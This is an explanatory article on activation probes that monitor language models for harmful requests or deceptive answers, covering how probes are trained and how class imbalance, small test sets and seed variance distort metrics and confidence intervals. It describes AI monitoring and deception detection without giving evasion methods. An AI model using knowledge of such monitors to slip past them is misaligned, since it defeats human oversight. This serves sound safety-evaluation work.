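# Class imbalance, small test sets and seed variance in safety classifiers built on model activations

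## What is an activation probe, and how is it tested?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text and outputs a score for one property of that text, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive. Developers use probes to monitor deployed models. According to the system card (safety document) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs activation classifiers alongside the Sol and Terra versions, and these classifiers can stop an unsafe answer midway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind uses probes to guard against misuse of its Gemini models.

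Developers test a probe by running it on labelled examples and counting its mistakes. The result is hard to interpret because the target behaviour is rare, so the test set often contains few examples of it, and because running the same training procedure twice can produce probes with different scores.

### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, a list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces about 65 million numbers.

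Few of those numbers can be interpreted on their own. Probing works because a property of the text often corresponds to a direction, meaning a set of weights for which the weighted sum of the numbers is high for texts that have the property and low for texts that lack it. A probe that computes such a sum is called a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, because a probe takes a reading at one point in the network without changing the network. In one such network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

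### Building a linear probe

Building a probe starts with labelled texts, some with the unwanted property (positives) and some without it (negatives). *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for harassment, violence and other restricted content. Labels for deception are harder to obtain. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) presented each of 306 true facts twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe receives only activations from the words of the fact, which are identical in both versions, so it cannot succeed by relying on the word "deceptive".

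The developer then runs the language model on every text and saves the activations from one layer, chosen by trial and error. Tillman and Mossing found that a layer about 75% of the way through their model worked roughly best. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of 80.

Texts differ in length, and the classifier needs one result per text, so the developer has to pool the tokens by keeping only the last token's vector, averaging over all tokens, or scoring each token and keeping the maximum. No method is best in every case. McKenzie and colleagues, who were looking for conversations in which an AI's answer could have serious consequences, got consistently poor results from the last token and good ones from the average. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging scaled activations did substantially worse than using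 the last token. On long inputs, a short harmful passage may have little effect on the average because most of the text is harmless. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, addressed this by keeping a running average of the token scores, with half the weight on the newest token, and using its highest value.

What remains is to find the weights, and the usual method is logistic regression. Write x for the pooled vector, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a constant. The probe computes

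z = w·x + b, and score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where w·x means "multiply each number by its weight and add up". The second formula squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy vector of two numbers, x = (2, −1), with w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.3. Then z = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the score is 0.69.

Training adjusts w and b to minimise the total loss over all training examples. The loss is −ln(score) for a positive example and −ln(1 − score) for a negative one. The toy example has a loss of 0.37 if it is positive and 1.17 if it is negative, so training pushes scores towards 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. With 8,192 weights and a few hundred examples, some choice of weights will separate the training examples perfectly even if the labels are random. Developers therefore add a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation.

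Finally, the developer picks a threshold, and the probe flags every example that scores above it. A probe that raises alarms at a fixed threshold is called a monitor. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another, and that on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. It advises anyone who deploys such a probe to recalibrate it on their own data.

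A multilayer probe puts a small neural network between the activations and the score, which lets it learn boundaries that a weighted sum cannot express. The one in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) has 256 intermediate units. An attention probe learns how to pool the tokens, with one list of weights for how much each token counts and another for what it contributes to the score. McKenzie and colleagues got their best overall results with attention probes, though the gain over simple averaging was small.

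### Why developers use probes

The main reason to use a probe is that it adds little computation. It reuses activations that the guarded model has to compute anyway, so the only new work is the weighted sum. The obvious alternative, a second language model that reads every conversation, adds much more. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 23.7% additional computation for the separate classifiers that guarded one of Anthropic's Claude models.

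By the estimates of McKenzie and colleagues, an averaging probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 8,192 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 140 billion for running the 70B model itself as a monitor. Even a probe that reads every layer is cheap: *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives about 377,000 operations per token for one on Google's Gemma 3 27B. (That figure assumes 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers and 5,376 numbers for the same model, which would make it about 667,000. It hardly matters at this scale.)

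A probe saves less computation if the model has to do extra work for it. Some developers append a question to the text, such as whether it contains harmful information, and probe the activations at the end of that question. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this adds 3% to the main model's computation, compared with 0.1% for a plain probe, although they describe the 0.1% as illustrative because the true value depends on confidential details.

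### Training, validation and test sets

Developers split the data into three sets, because testing a probe on its own training examples would mostly measure how well it had memorised them. They fit the probe's weights on the training set, then use the validation set to choose the layer, pooling method, amount of regularisation and threshold. They keep the test set out of all these decisions and use it to calculate the score they report. They can't use the validation set for this, because they have already chosen the options that happened to do well on it.

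Kramár and colleagues follow this scheme. They choose the threshold on validation data, measure errors on separate test data, and keep each prompt in only one of the three sets. Many studies use a simpler split. Tillman and Mossing put 80% of their data into training and 20% into testing. One of their datasets contained several answers to the same question, so they kept all the answers to a question in the same set, since a probe could otherwise recognise questions it had already seen. The 80/20 split left 149 positives and 373 negatives in the harassment test set.

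When data are even scarcer, developers use cross-validation. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) used it on two collections of social-media posts, one of which had only 400 posts. The method divides the posts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The reported score is the average of the five test scores. The study used the stratified form, in which every part has the same share of positives.

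A probe trained on four fifths of a dataset may do well on the remaining fifth by picking up a quirk that the whole dataset shares. Bajwa and Poesio therefore rely mainly on test sets from other sources. One of these, on deception, has just 54 examples, an honest and a deceptive version of each of 27 scenarios.

Several steps in this process involve chance. A computer generates "random" numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers. Depending on the program, the seed can determine which examples are used for training and which for testing, the order of the training examples, and the probe's starting weights. Bajwa and Poesio use seed 42 throughout so that others can repeat their results. They also train their attention probe with three seeds and average the scores.

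Starting weights matter much less for logistic regression probes than for multilayer or attention probes. Alain and Bengio point out that logistic regression on fixed data is a convex problem, which means that the loss has no false minimum where training could get stuck. With regularisation, there is exactly one best set of weights, and every run that continues long enough will reach it. Multilayer and attention probes have no such guarantee, so different starting weights can produce different probes. A new split of the data changes the result for any kind of probe.

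### The metrics

Suppose a monitor goes through a test set of 100 positives and 100 negatives. It flags 90 of the positives (hits) and 5 of the negatives (false alarms). A table of these counts is a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Negatives | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

Every metric that depends on a threshold comes from these four counts.

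| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of positives in the data | 100 / 200 | 50% |
| Accuracy | share of examples classified correctly | (90 + 95) / 200 | 92.5% |
| True-positive rate (recall) | share of positives flagged | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of negatives flagged | 5 / 100 | 5% |
| Precision | share of flagged examples that are positives | 90 / 95 | 94.7% |
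| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 90 / (2 × 90 + 5 + 10) | 0.923 |

Prevalence describes the data, and the other five measures describe the monitor's performance on it. F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because it stays close to the lower of the two. A monitor with perfect precision that catches only 10% of positives has an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.55. F1 also does not count the 95 negatives that the monitor correctly let through.

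The true-positive rate and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the confusion matrix. Precision uses a column, which mixes positives and negatives, so it changes with their proportions even if both rates stay the same.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half. Take three positives with scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negatives with scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. That makes nine pairs:

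- The positive at 0.9 beats all three negatives: 3 points.
- The positive at 0.7 also beats all three: 3 points.
- The positive at 0.4 loses to 0.6, ties with 0.4 and beats 0.1: 1.5 points.

The AUROC is 7.5 / 9, or 0.83. A probe that ranks every positive above every negative gets 1, and one that scores at random gets about 0.5. The name refers to the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and here that area is also 0.83.

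Accuracy on these six examples depends on the threshold. The monitor gets four right at 0.5 and five at 0.65. This dependence is the main argument for AUROC in probe research. For example, Bajwa and Poesio compare two kinds of linear probe whose scores lie on different scales, so comparing them at any single threshold would be unfair.

However, AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. McKenzie and colleagues' probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on test data unlike their training data, but their best probe caught 43% of positives when the threshold was set to flag only 1% of negatives. Many papers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

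### Three questions about a score

Whether a metric is suitable depends on the prevalence of positives. The example above has as many positives as negatives, and McKenzie and colleagues deliberately balanced their test sets in the same way. Real traffic contains far fewer positives, so precision there would be lower than the 94.7% in the example.

The test set also has to be large enough to give a precise score. One additional miss lowers the true-positive rate by 1 percentage point when there are 100 positives, and by 3.7 points when there are 27, as in Bajwa and Poesio's small deception set. A different sample of examples from the same source would have given a somewhat different score. This variation is called test-set sampling error, and only more test examples reduce it.

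Retraining a probe with the same procedure but a different random seed can change its score. This variation is called seed variance, and a larger test set does not remove it.

Error bars in published work often cover only one of these sources of variation. McKenzie and colleagues compute theirs from three training runs, which captures variation between seeds but not variation from the choice of test examples, of which one of their medical datasets had 86. Bajwa and Poesio use the bootstrap, which resamples the test examples with replacement and recomputes the score each time, so their intervals cover only test-set variation. Cross-validation mixes the two. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* reports an AUROC of 0.817 ± 0.050 for one model on its 400 posts, but both the training posts and the test posts changed from fold to fold, so readers can't tell from the 0.050 which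 of them caused the spread.

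## How does class imbalance change accuracy, F1 and AUROC?

The example monitor's precision of 94.7% holds only when half the examples are positive. In traffic with one positive per hundred messages, its precision would be about 15%, because there are 99 negatives for every positive and 5% of the negatives cause false alarms.

### Accuracy, precision and F1 at different prevalences

Three numbers determine all the threshold metrics: the prevalence p, the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR). Among all examples, hits make up a share p·TPR and false alarms a share (1 − p)·FPR. It follows that

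accuracy = p·TPR + (1 − p)·(1 − FPR)

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

F1 = 2p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR + p)

The table applies these formulas to the monitor with rates of 90% and 5%.

| Prevalence | Hits per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 0.945 | 0.667 | 0.766 |
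| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 0.950 | 0.154 | 0.263 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 0.950 | 0.018 | 0.035 |

When prevalence falls from 10% to 0.1%, the number of hits falls by a factor of 100, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. Once positives are rare, precision is roughly p·TPR/FPR, where p is prevalence, so a tenfold drop in prevalence cuts precision about tenfold. Accuracy rises slightly because almost every example is a negative, and the monitor classifies 95% of negatives correctly.

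At a prevalence of 0.1%, a monitor that catches 90% of positives needs a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct. Showing that the rate is this low requires a large set of negatives.

### What a classifier scores without looking at the data

At prevalence p, a program that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 1 − p. At a prevalence of 1%, its accuracy is 99%, compared with 95% for the monitor in the table. A monitor is more accurate than this program only if its precision is above 50%. For a monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, that requires a prevalence above 5.3%.

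F1 has a different trivial baseline. The constant answer "negative" has no hits and an F1 of 0, but always answering "positive" gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p, hence

F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

An F1 score is hard to interpret without the prevalence, because the F1 from flagging every example falls from 0.667 at 50% prevalence to 0.182 at 10%, 0.020 at 1% and 0.002 at 0.1%. An F1 of 0.65 on a balanced test set is therefore worse than flagging everything, whereas the monitor's F1 of 0.263 at 1% prevalence is 13 times what flagging everything would score.

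Accuracy is the usual measure in classification research generally. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) cites a meta-analysis by Jamain in which about 97% of reported results were error rates (one minus accuracy).

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to predict, from activations at the end of a harmful request, whether a language model will propose a harmful tool call, such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. It covers 2,560 responses from each of three models and compares every probe with a majority-class baseline, which always gives the more common answer.

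| Model | Unsafe share of labelled responses | Probe accuracy | Majority-class baseline | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.08% | 93.83% | 99.92% | 96.91% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 12.4% | 83.21% | 87.57% | 85.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 73.39% | 67.49% | 73.66% |

Only the Llama probe is more accurate than its baseline, although it has the lowest accuracy of the probes and the Qwen probe has the highest. Qwen produced 2 unsafe responses in 2,560. The published figures imply that the probe caught both but also flagged about 158 safe responses, so its precision was about 1.3%.

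### Converting a balanced-test result to real use

If a paper gives both rates, a reader can put any prevalence into the formulas above. Where it gives only precision, it is easier to work with odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus that probability:

precision odds = prevalence odds × TPR / FPR.

On a balanced test set the prevalence odds are 1, so the precision odds equal TPR/FPR, which is 18 for the example monitor. At 1% prevalence the prevalence odds are 1/99, so the precision odds fall to 18/99 = 0.18 and precision is 0.18/1.18, or 15%. If the test set was not balanced, the reader first divides the precision odds by the test set's prevalence odds to get TPR/FPR.

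McKenzie and colleagues' best probe has a true positive rate of 43% and a false positive rate of 1%, a ratio of 43. Its precision would be 98% on a balanced test set, 30% if 1% of examples were positive, and 4% if 0.1% were.

This conversion assumes that both rates carry over to real use, which is safe if real use differs from the test only in the proportion of positives and negatives. Usually the kind of example differs too. Harmless prompts that sounded harmful set off many false alarms in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, so the overall false-positive rate depends on how common such prompts are. If a monitor flags 35% of them and 0.5% of all other harmless prompts, its false-positive rate is 1.2% when they make up 2% of harmless traffic and 18% when they make up half. A test set filled with difficult negatives will therefore overestimate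 the false-positive rate in real use, and one with only easy negatives will underestimate it.

The rates can also get so much worse on a different kind of data that adjusting for prevalence cannot correct the problem. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a language model that has to decide whether to join a group conversation or stay silent. The probes they trained for this decision on reconstructed three-line excerpts did little better than chance on complete conversations.

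The prevalence in real use is often unknown as well. In principle the developer can work it out from the share of traffic that the monitor flags:

p = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In practice, estimating prevalence from the share of traffic flagged fails for rare behaviour. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the example monitor flags 5.085% of traffic, compared with 5% if there were no positives. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the assumed false-positive rate would shift the estimated prevalence by more than the true prevalence. Reporting precision at several plausible prevalences is more honest than picking one.

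### Why AUROC stays the same

AUROC compares a random positive with a random negative, so it does not depend on how many of each there are. If each negative in the previous section's six scored examples appeared 100 times instead of once, the number of pairs would rise from 9 to 900 and the points from 7.5 to 750, so the AUROC would still be 0.83. The precision at a threshold of 0.5 would drop from 2 in 3 to 2 in 102.

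AUROC's stability is useful when test sets differ in their share of positives. Mendi and Bent used AUROC as the main measure for their probes because only about 13% of their data was positive, so always predicting negative would have been about 87% accurate.

However, a high AUROC is compatible with an unusable monitor. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the metric in a form that makes this easy to see:

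AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(s),

where s runs over the scores of the positives and FPR(s) is the share of negatives that score above s. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore means that, on average, 1% of negatives outscore a positive. Among 100,000 messages with 100 positives, 1% of the negatives is 999 messages. A reviewer who reads from the highest score downwards will, on average, have read 999 harmless messages before reaching any given positive.

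AUROC also does not show whether a threshold is badly placed. When Mendi and Bent fine-tuned their language model on a mixture with 50% positives, it began to speak far too often. Its macro-F1 (an average over both classes) fell from 0.536 to 0.357, while its AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.637 to 0.66.

### The dispute over the precision-recall area

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it (AUPRC) is roughly the average precision when the threshold is set at each positive example's score in turn. Many researchers think AUPRC should replace AUROC when positives are rare.

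*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) is often cited on this question. Its argument is that the false-positive rate divides false alarms by the number of negatives, while precision divides true positives by the number of examples flagged. With 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, 20 extra false alarms raise the false-positive rate by only 1 percentage point, which is hardly visible on a ROC curve. If the monitor had caught all 20 positives without a false alarm, the same alarms would cut its precision from 100% to 50%.

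Davis and Goadrich also proved that, on a given test set, each point on the ROC curve corresponds to the same confusion matrix as a point on the precision-recall curve, as long as recall is above zero. They showed that if one probe's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the same is true of their precision-recall curves. The areas can therefore rank two probes differently only if the curves cross. In one example of this, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, the first classifier had a lower AUROC than the second (0.813 against 0.875) but a much higher AUPRC (0.514 against 0.038). The first put over half of the positives near the very top of its ranking and did poorly on the rest.

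Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that people misread ROC plots of imbalanced data because a small false-positive rate looks reassuring, whereas precision directly gives the share of alarms that will be correct. They also consider the area under the precision-recall curve effective for comparing classifiers.

The same authors point out that a classifier that scores at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.3 is worse than chance on a balanced test set but 30 times chance at a prevalence of 1%, so AUPRCs from test sets with different prevalences are not comparable.

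McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that AUPRC is better under class imbalance. Their formula for it is

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [FPR(s) / share of all examples that score above s],

with s again running over the scores of the positives. Apart from the fixed factor 1 − p, the only difference from AUROC is the division by the share of examples above s, which they call the firing rate. That share is small at the top of the ranking, so a false positive there costs much more than one further down.

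Suppose a ranking of ten examples has positives in places 2 and 8 and negatives in the other eight. The AUROC is 9/16, or 0.563, and the average precision is (1/2 + 2/8)/2, or 0.375. Swapping a positive with the negative just above it corrects one mistake.

| Change | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| Positive moves from place 2 to place 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Positive moves from place 8 to place 7 | 0.625 | 0.393 |

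Either swap adds the same amount to the AUROC, but the swap at the top adds 0.25 to the average precision and the one near the bottom adds 0.018. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, whatever the prevalence. They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter in use. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are a serious problem and only the top of the ranking counts, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC where missed positives are a serious problem, or where nobody yet knows how the classifier will be used.

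Their second objection is that when positives are much rarer in one group than in another, the correction that raises AUPRC most tends to be in the group where they are more common. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing among random changes by AUPRC improved the ranking within the first group and worsened it within the second. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences and clearer where they differed more. For a safety monitor, the groups could be topics or languages, and a developer who selects probes by AUPRC might neglect the topic in which harmful requests are rarest.

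McDermott and colleagues also searched over 1.5 million papers for the claim and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited no source for it. Papers most often attributed the claim to Davis and Goadrich (144 citations), who recommended the curve but never said that the area under it was preferable.

Much of the disagreement comes from the papers' different purposes. McDermott and colleagues are concerned with choosing between models, for which the absolute score is irrelevant. Saito and Rehmsmeier want readers to understand how a classifier will perform, and an AUROC of 0.99 can mislead them about that. Neither AUROC nor AUPRC suits a safety monitor particularly well. Missing a dangerous answer can do serious harm, which favors AUROC, but the monitor has to run at a high threshold because reviewers can handle only a limited number of alarms, which favors AUPRC. The true-positive rate at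 a false-positive rate the developer can tolerate is a more direct measure of the monitor's practical performance than either.

Anyone who reports AUPRC should check how the software computes it, because precision does not change linearly between two points on the curve. In an example from Davis and Goadrich with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.031.

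### Balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives that the monitor flags and the share of negatives that it lets through:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2.

Balanced accuracy is 0.925 for the example monitor at every prevalence, and 0.5 for any classifier that always gives the same answer. This makes it a sensible metric for choosing a layer, which is how Bonás and colleagues used it. Selecting by plain accuracy would have favoured a Qwen probe that never flagged anything.

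Balanced accuracy has the same weakness as AUROC when used to describe how a monitor would perform. The Qwen probe had a balanced accuracy of 96.91% but a precision of about 1.3%. Balanced accuracy counts one missed positive as much as 99 false alarms when 1% of examples are positive, and as much as 1,279 false alarms in the Qwen data. These weights come from the ratio of negatives to positives in the test set. A developer may want to weight errors this way, but should choose the weights based on how bad each kind of error is.

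The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true labels and the monitor's decisions. It uses all four cells of the confusion matrix:

MCC = (hits × correct passes − false alarms × misses) / √(flagged × unflagged × positives × negatives).

Correct passes are the negatives that the monitor let through. For the balanced confusion matrix, the Matthews correlation coefficient is (90 × 95 − 5 × 10) / √(95 × 105 × 100 × 100), or 0.851. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random flagging scores about 0. If a monitor gives every example the same answer, the formula gives 0/0, which software usually reports as 0.

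Unlike balanced accuracy, MCC falls when positives become rarer. The example monitor's MCC is 0.746 at 10% prevalence, 0.360 at 1% and 0.122 at 0.1%. The Qwen probe's would be about 0.11, which reflects its many false alarms far better than 96.91% does. But because MCC depends on prevalence, it, like F1, can't be used to compare results from test sets with different proportions of positives. It is also harder to interpret. Saito and Rehmsmeier compare two small datasets, one with 50% positives and one with 25%, on which a classifier has the same two rates. MCC falls from 0.2 to 0.17, while precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33. They prefer precision because anyone can understand "33% of alarms are correct". MCC is a useful single summary of results on one test set if the two rates and the prevalence are reported with it.

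### One monitor, several F1 scores

F1 depends on which class the developer treats as positive. Harmful examples are the natural choice, but software may use whichever class has the label 1, and some papers average over both classes. For the example monitor at 1% prevalence, all of the following are "the F1 score":

| Version | Value |
|---|---|
| Harmful examples as the positive class | 0.263 |
| Harmless examples as the positive class | 0.974 |
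| Macro-F1: plain average of the two | 0.618 |
| Weighted F1: average weighted by class size | 0.967 |
| Micro-F1: counts pooled over both classes (equal to accuracy) | 0.950 |

Macro-F1 gives the rare class half the weight, but a monitor that never raises an alarm still scores (1 − p)/(2 − p), which is close to 0.5 when the positive rate p is small. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, GPT-4o without step-by-step reasoning missed every moment at which it should have spoken and still had a macro-F1 of 0.462. The best reasoning policy they trained scored 0.549. They print the missed and false interventions next to each score. Without those columns, a reader could take 0.462 for a mediocre result, when the policy had missed every intervention it should have made.

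Cross-validation adds another ambiguity, because there are several ways to combine the folds. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, show how far apart the answers can be. They split 1,504 texts, of which 15 were positives, into four folds. Precision ranged from 24% to 100% across the folds, and the same results gave three different F1 scores:

- 58% from adding up hits, false alarms and misses over all folds and computing F1 once;
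- 69% from computing F1 in each fold and averaging;
- 73% from averaging precision and recall over the folds and computing F1 from the averages.

In a million simulated cross-validations of a classifier with a true F1 of 80%, only the first method, pooling the counts, was almost free of bias. The other methods' errors grew as positives became rarer.

The problem is worse when the classifier flags nothing in a fold, because precision is then 0/0. In a second example with 16 positives, this happened in one of four folds. F1 was 77% when computed on the pooled folds. Averaged across folds, it was 67% if that fold was scored as zero and 89% if it was left out. Software that silently drops such folds removes the ones on which the classifier did badly.

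For AUROC, the opposite advice is to compute it in each fold and then average the results. Each fold has its own trained classifier, and a score of 0.6 from one may mean something different from 0.6 from another. In Forman and Scholz's example, the four folds had AUROCs between 87% and 96%, averaging 92%, but ranking all the scores together gave an AUROC of 80%. AUROC is undefined for a fold without any positives. Stratified folds prevent this as long as there are at least as many positives as folds.

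## How uncertain is a score from a small test set?

A monitor that catches 19 of 20 positives has a measured true-positive rate of 95%. If its long-run rate is also 95%, then in another sample of 20 positives from the same source it would catch all 20 36% of the time, 19 38% of the time, and 17 or fewer 8% of the time. A single test of this size can't distinguish this monitor from one that catches 85% of positives.

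A confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the observed result. If we drew many test sets and computed a 95% interval from each, 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually do is the method's coverage. All the methods below assume that test examples are independent. Related examples, such as steps from one agent run, need to be resampled by group instead.

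### Intervals for a rate

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which the average of many independent measurements is approximately normally distributed. For a rate r measured on n examples, the 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n).

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For 19 hits in 20 it is 0.049, which gives an interval from 85.4% to 104.6%. For 20 hits in 20 it is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 examples can't prove that the monitor is perfect.

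Wilson's interval fixes this by calculating the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of the measured one. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the measured rate. A true rate of 76.4%, for example, has a standard error of 9.5 points with 20 positives, and 1.96 × 9.5 is 18.6, exactly the distance to 95%. This makes 76.4% the lower end. Solving for both ends, with z = 1.96, gives

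centre = (r + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²).

For 19 of 20 the centre is 87.7% and the half-width 11.4 points, so the interval is 76.4% to 99.1%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the true rate at which 19 or more hits would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the rate at which 19 or fewer would. It guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate but is usually wider than necessary.

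The Beta-posterior interval is Bayesian and assumes that, before any data are collected, every true rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After h hits and m misses, the posterior is a Beta(1 + h, 1 + m) distribution, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

| Method | 19 of 20 positives caught | 20 of 20 caught | 5 false alarms in 100 negatives | 0 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
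| Normal approximation | 85.4–104.6% | 100–100% | 0.7–9.3% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 76.4–99.1% | 83.9–100% | 2.2–11.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 75.1–99.9% | 83.2–100% | 1.6–11.3% | 0–3.6% |
| Beta posterior | 76.2–98.8% | 83.9–99.9% | 2.2–11.2% | 0.03–3.6% |

The rule of three is a shortcut for the last column. If a monitor raises no false alarms in n negatives, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. This is because a monitor with false-positive rate f raises no false alarms in n negatives with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. No false alarms in 100 negatives is therefore consistent with a rate as high as about 3%. The table's limits are slightly higher because its intervals leave 2.5% on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. The rule also applies to missed positives. If a monitor detects all 20 of 20 positives,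 the upper limit on its miss rate is about 14%, or 15% by the shortcut.

These ranges make the precision estimates in the previous section uncertain. The example monitor's 5 false alarms in 100 negatives are compatible with a false-positive rate from 2.2% to 11.2%. If we take its 90% true-positive rate as exact, its precision at 1% prevalence could be from about 8% to 30%, compared with the point estimate of 15%.

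### Is the normal approximation good enough?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using the central limit theorem (CLT) to compute standard errors for language model evaluations. Miller treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger set, and suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under every score. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the metric is complicated. He assumes a large number of questions, and most of his examples have thousands.

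Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that specialised test sets are often much smaller. They checked the methods on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 examples), or 80,000 test sets in total. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

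Even with 100 examples, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than intended on small test sets. Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals came close to the intended coverage at every size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over true rates from 0 to 1. The normal approximation works best in the middle of that range, but useful monitors have true-positive rates near 1 and false-positive rates near 0. If the true-positive rate is 95%, summing the binomial probabilities shows that the normal-approximation interval contains it 88% of the time with 100 positives and 64% with 20. Most of the failures with 20 positives are perfect scores, for which the interval has zero width. With 20 positives, Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals contain the true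 rate 92% of the time, and Clopper-Pearson intervals 98%.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept the CLT for test sets with thousands of examples, but decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use (the Python library SciPy computes Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals in one line) and do no worse on large test sets. This argument is convincing for probes because the n in the formula for the true-positive rate is the number of positives, so a test set of 5,000 messages with only 30 positives is small for estimating that rate.

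The Beta posterior starts from a uniform prior, which treats a true-positive rate of 10% as equally likely as one of 90%, an assumption developers rarely hold. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad while keeping the uniform prior in the analysis. The Beta intervals generally covered the true rate at least as often as the CLT intervals did.

F1 needs a different calculation because it is not an average over examples. Bowyer and colleagues add 1 to each of the four counts in the confusion matrix and use the results as parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to several shares that sum to 1. They draw 2,000 sets of shares from it, compute F1 for each, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval. For the example monitor's balanced test set, this gives an interval of about 0.87 to 0.95 around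 the measured 0.923. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true F1 about as often as intended, while bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

The Dirichlet method treats the number of positives as random. If the developer fixed that number in advance, as in a balanced test set, it is better to draw the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate from separate Beta distributions. Each pair of draws then gives a value for precision or F1 at any chosen prevalence. At the prevalence expected in real use, these values give an interval for the score there, provided that both rates stay the same.

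### The standard error of AUROC

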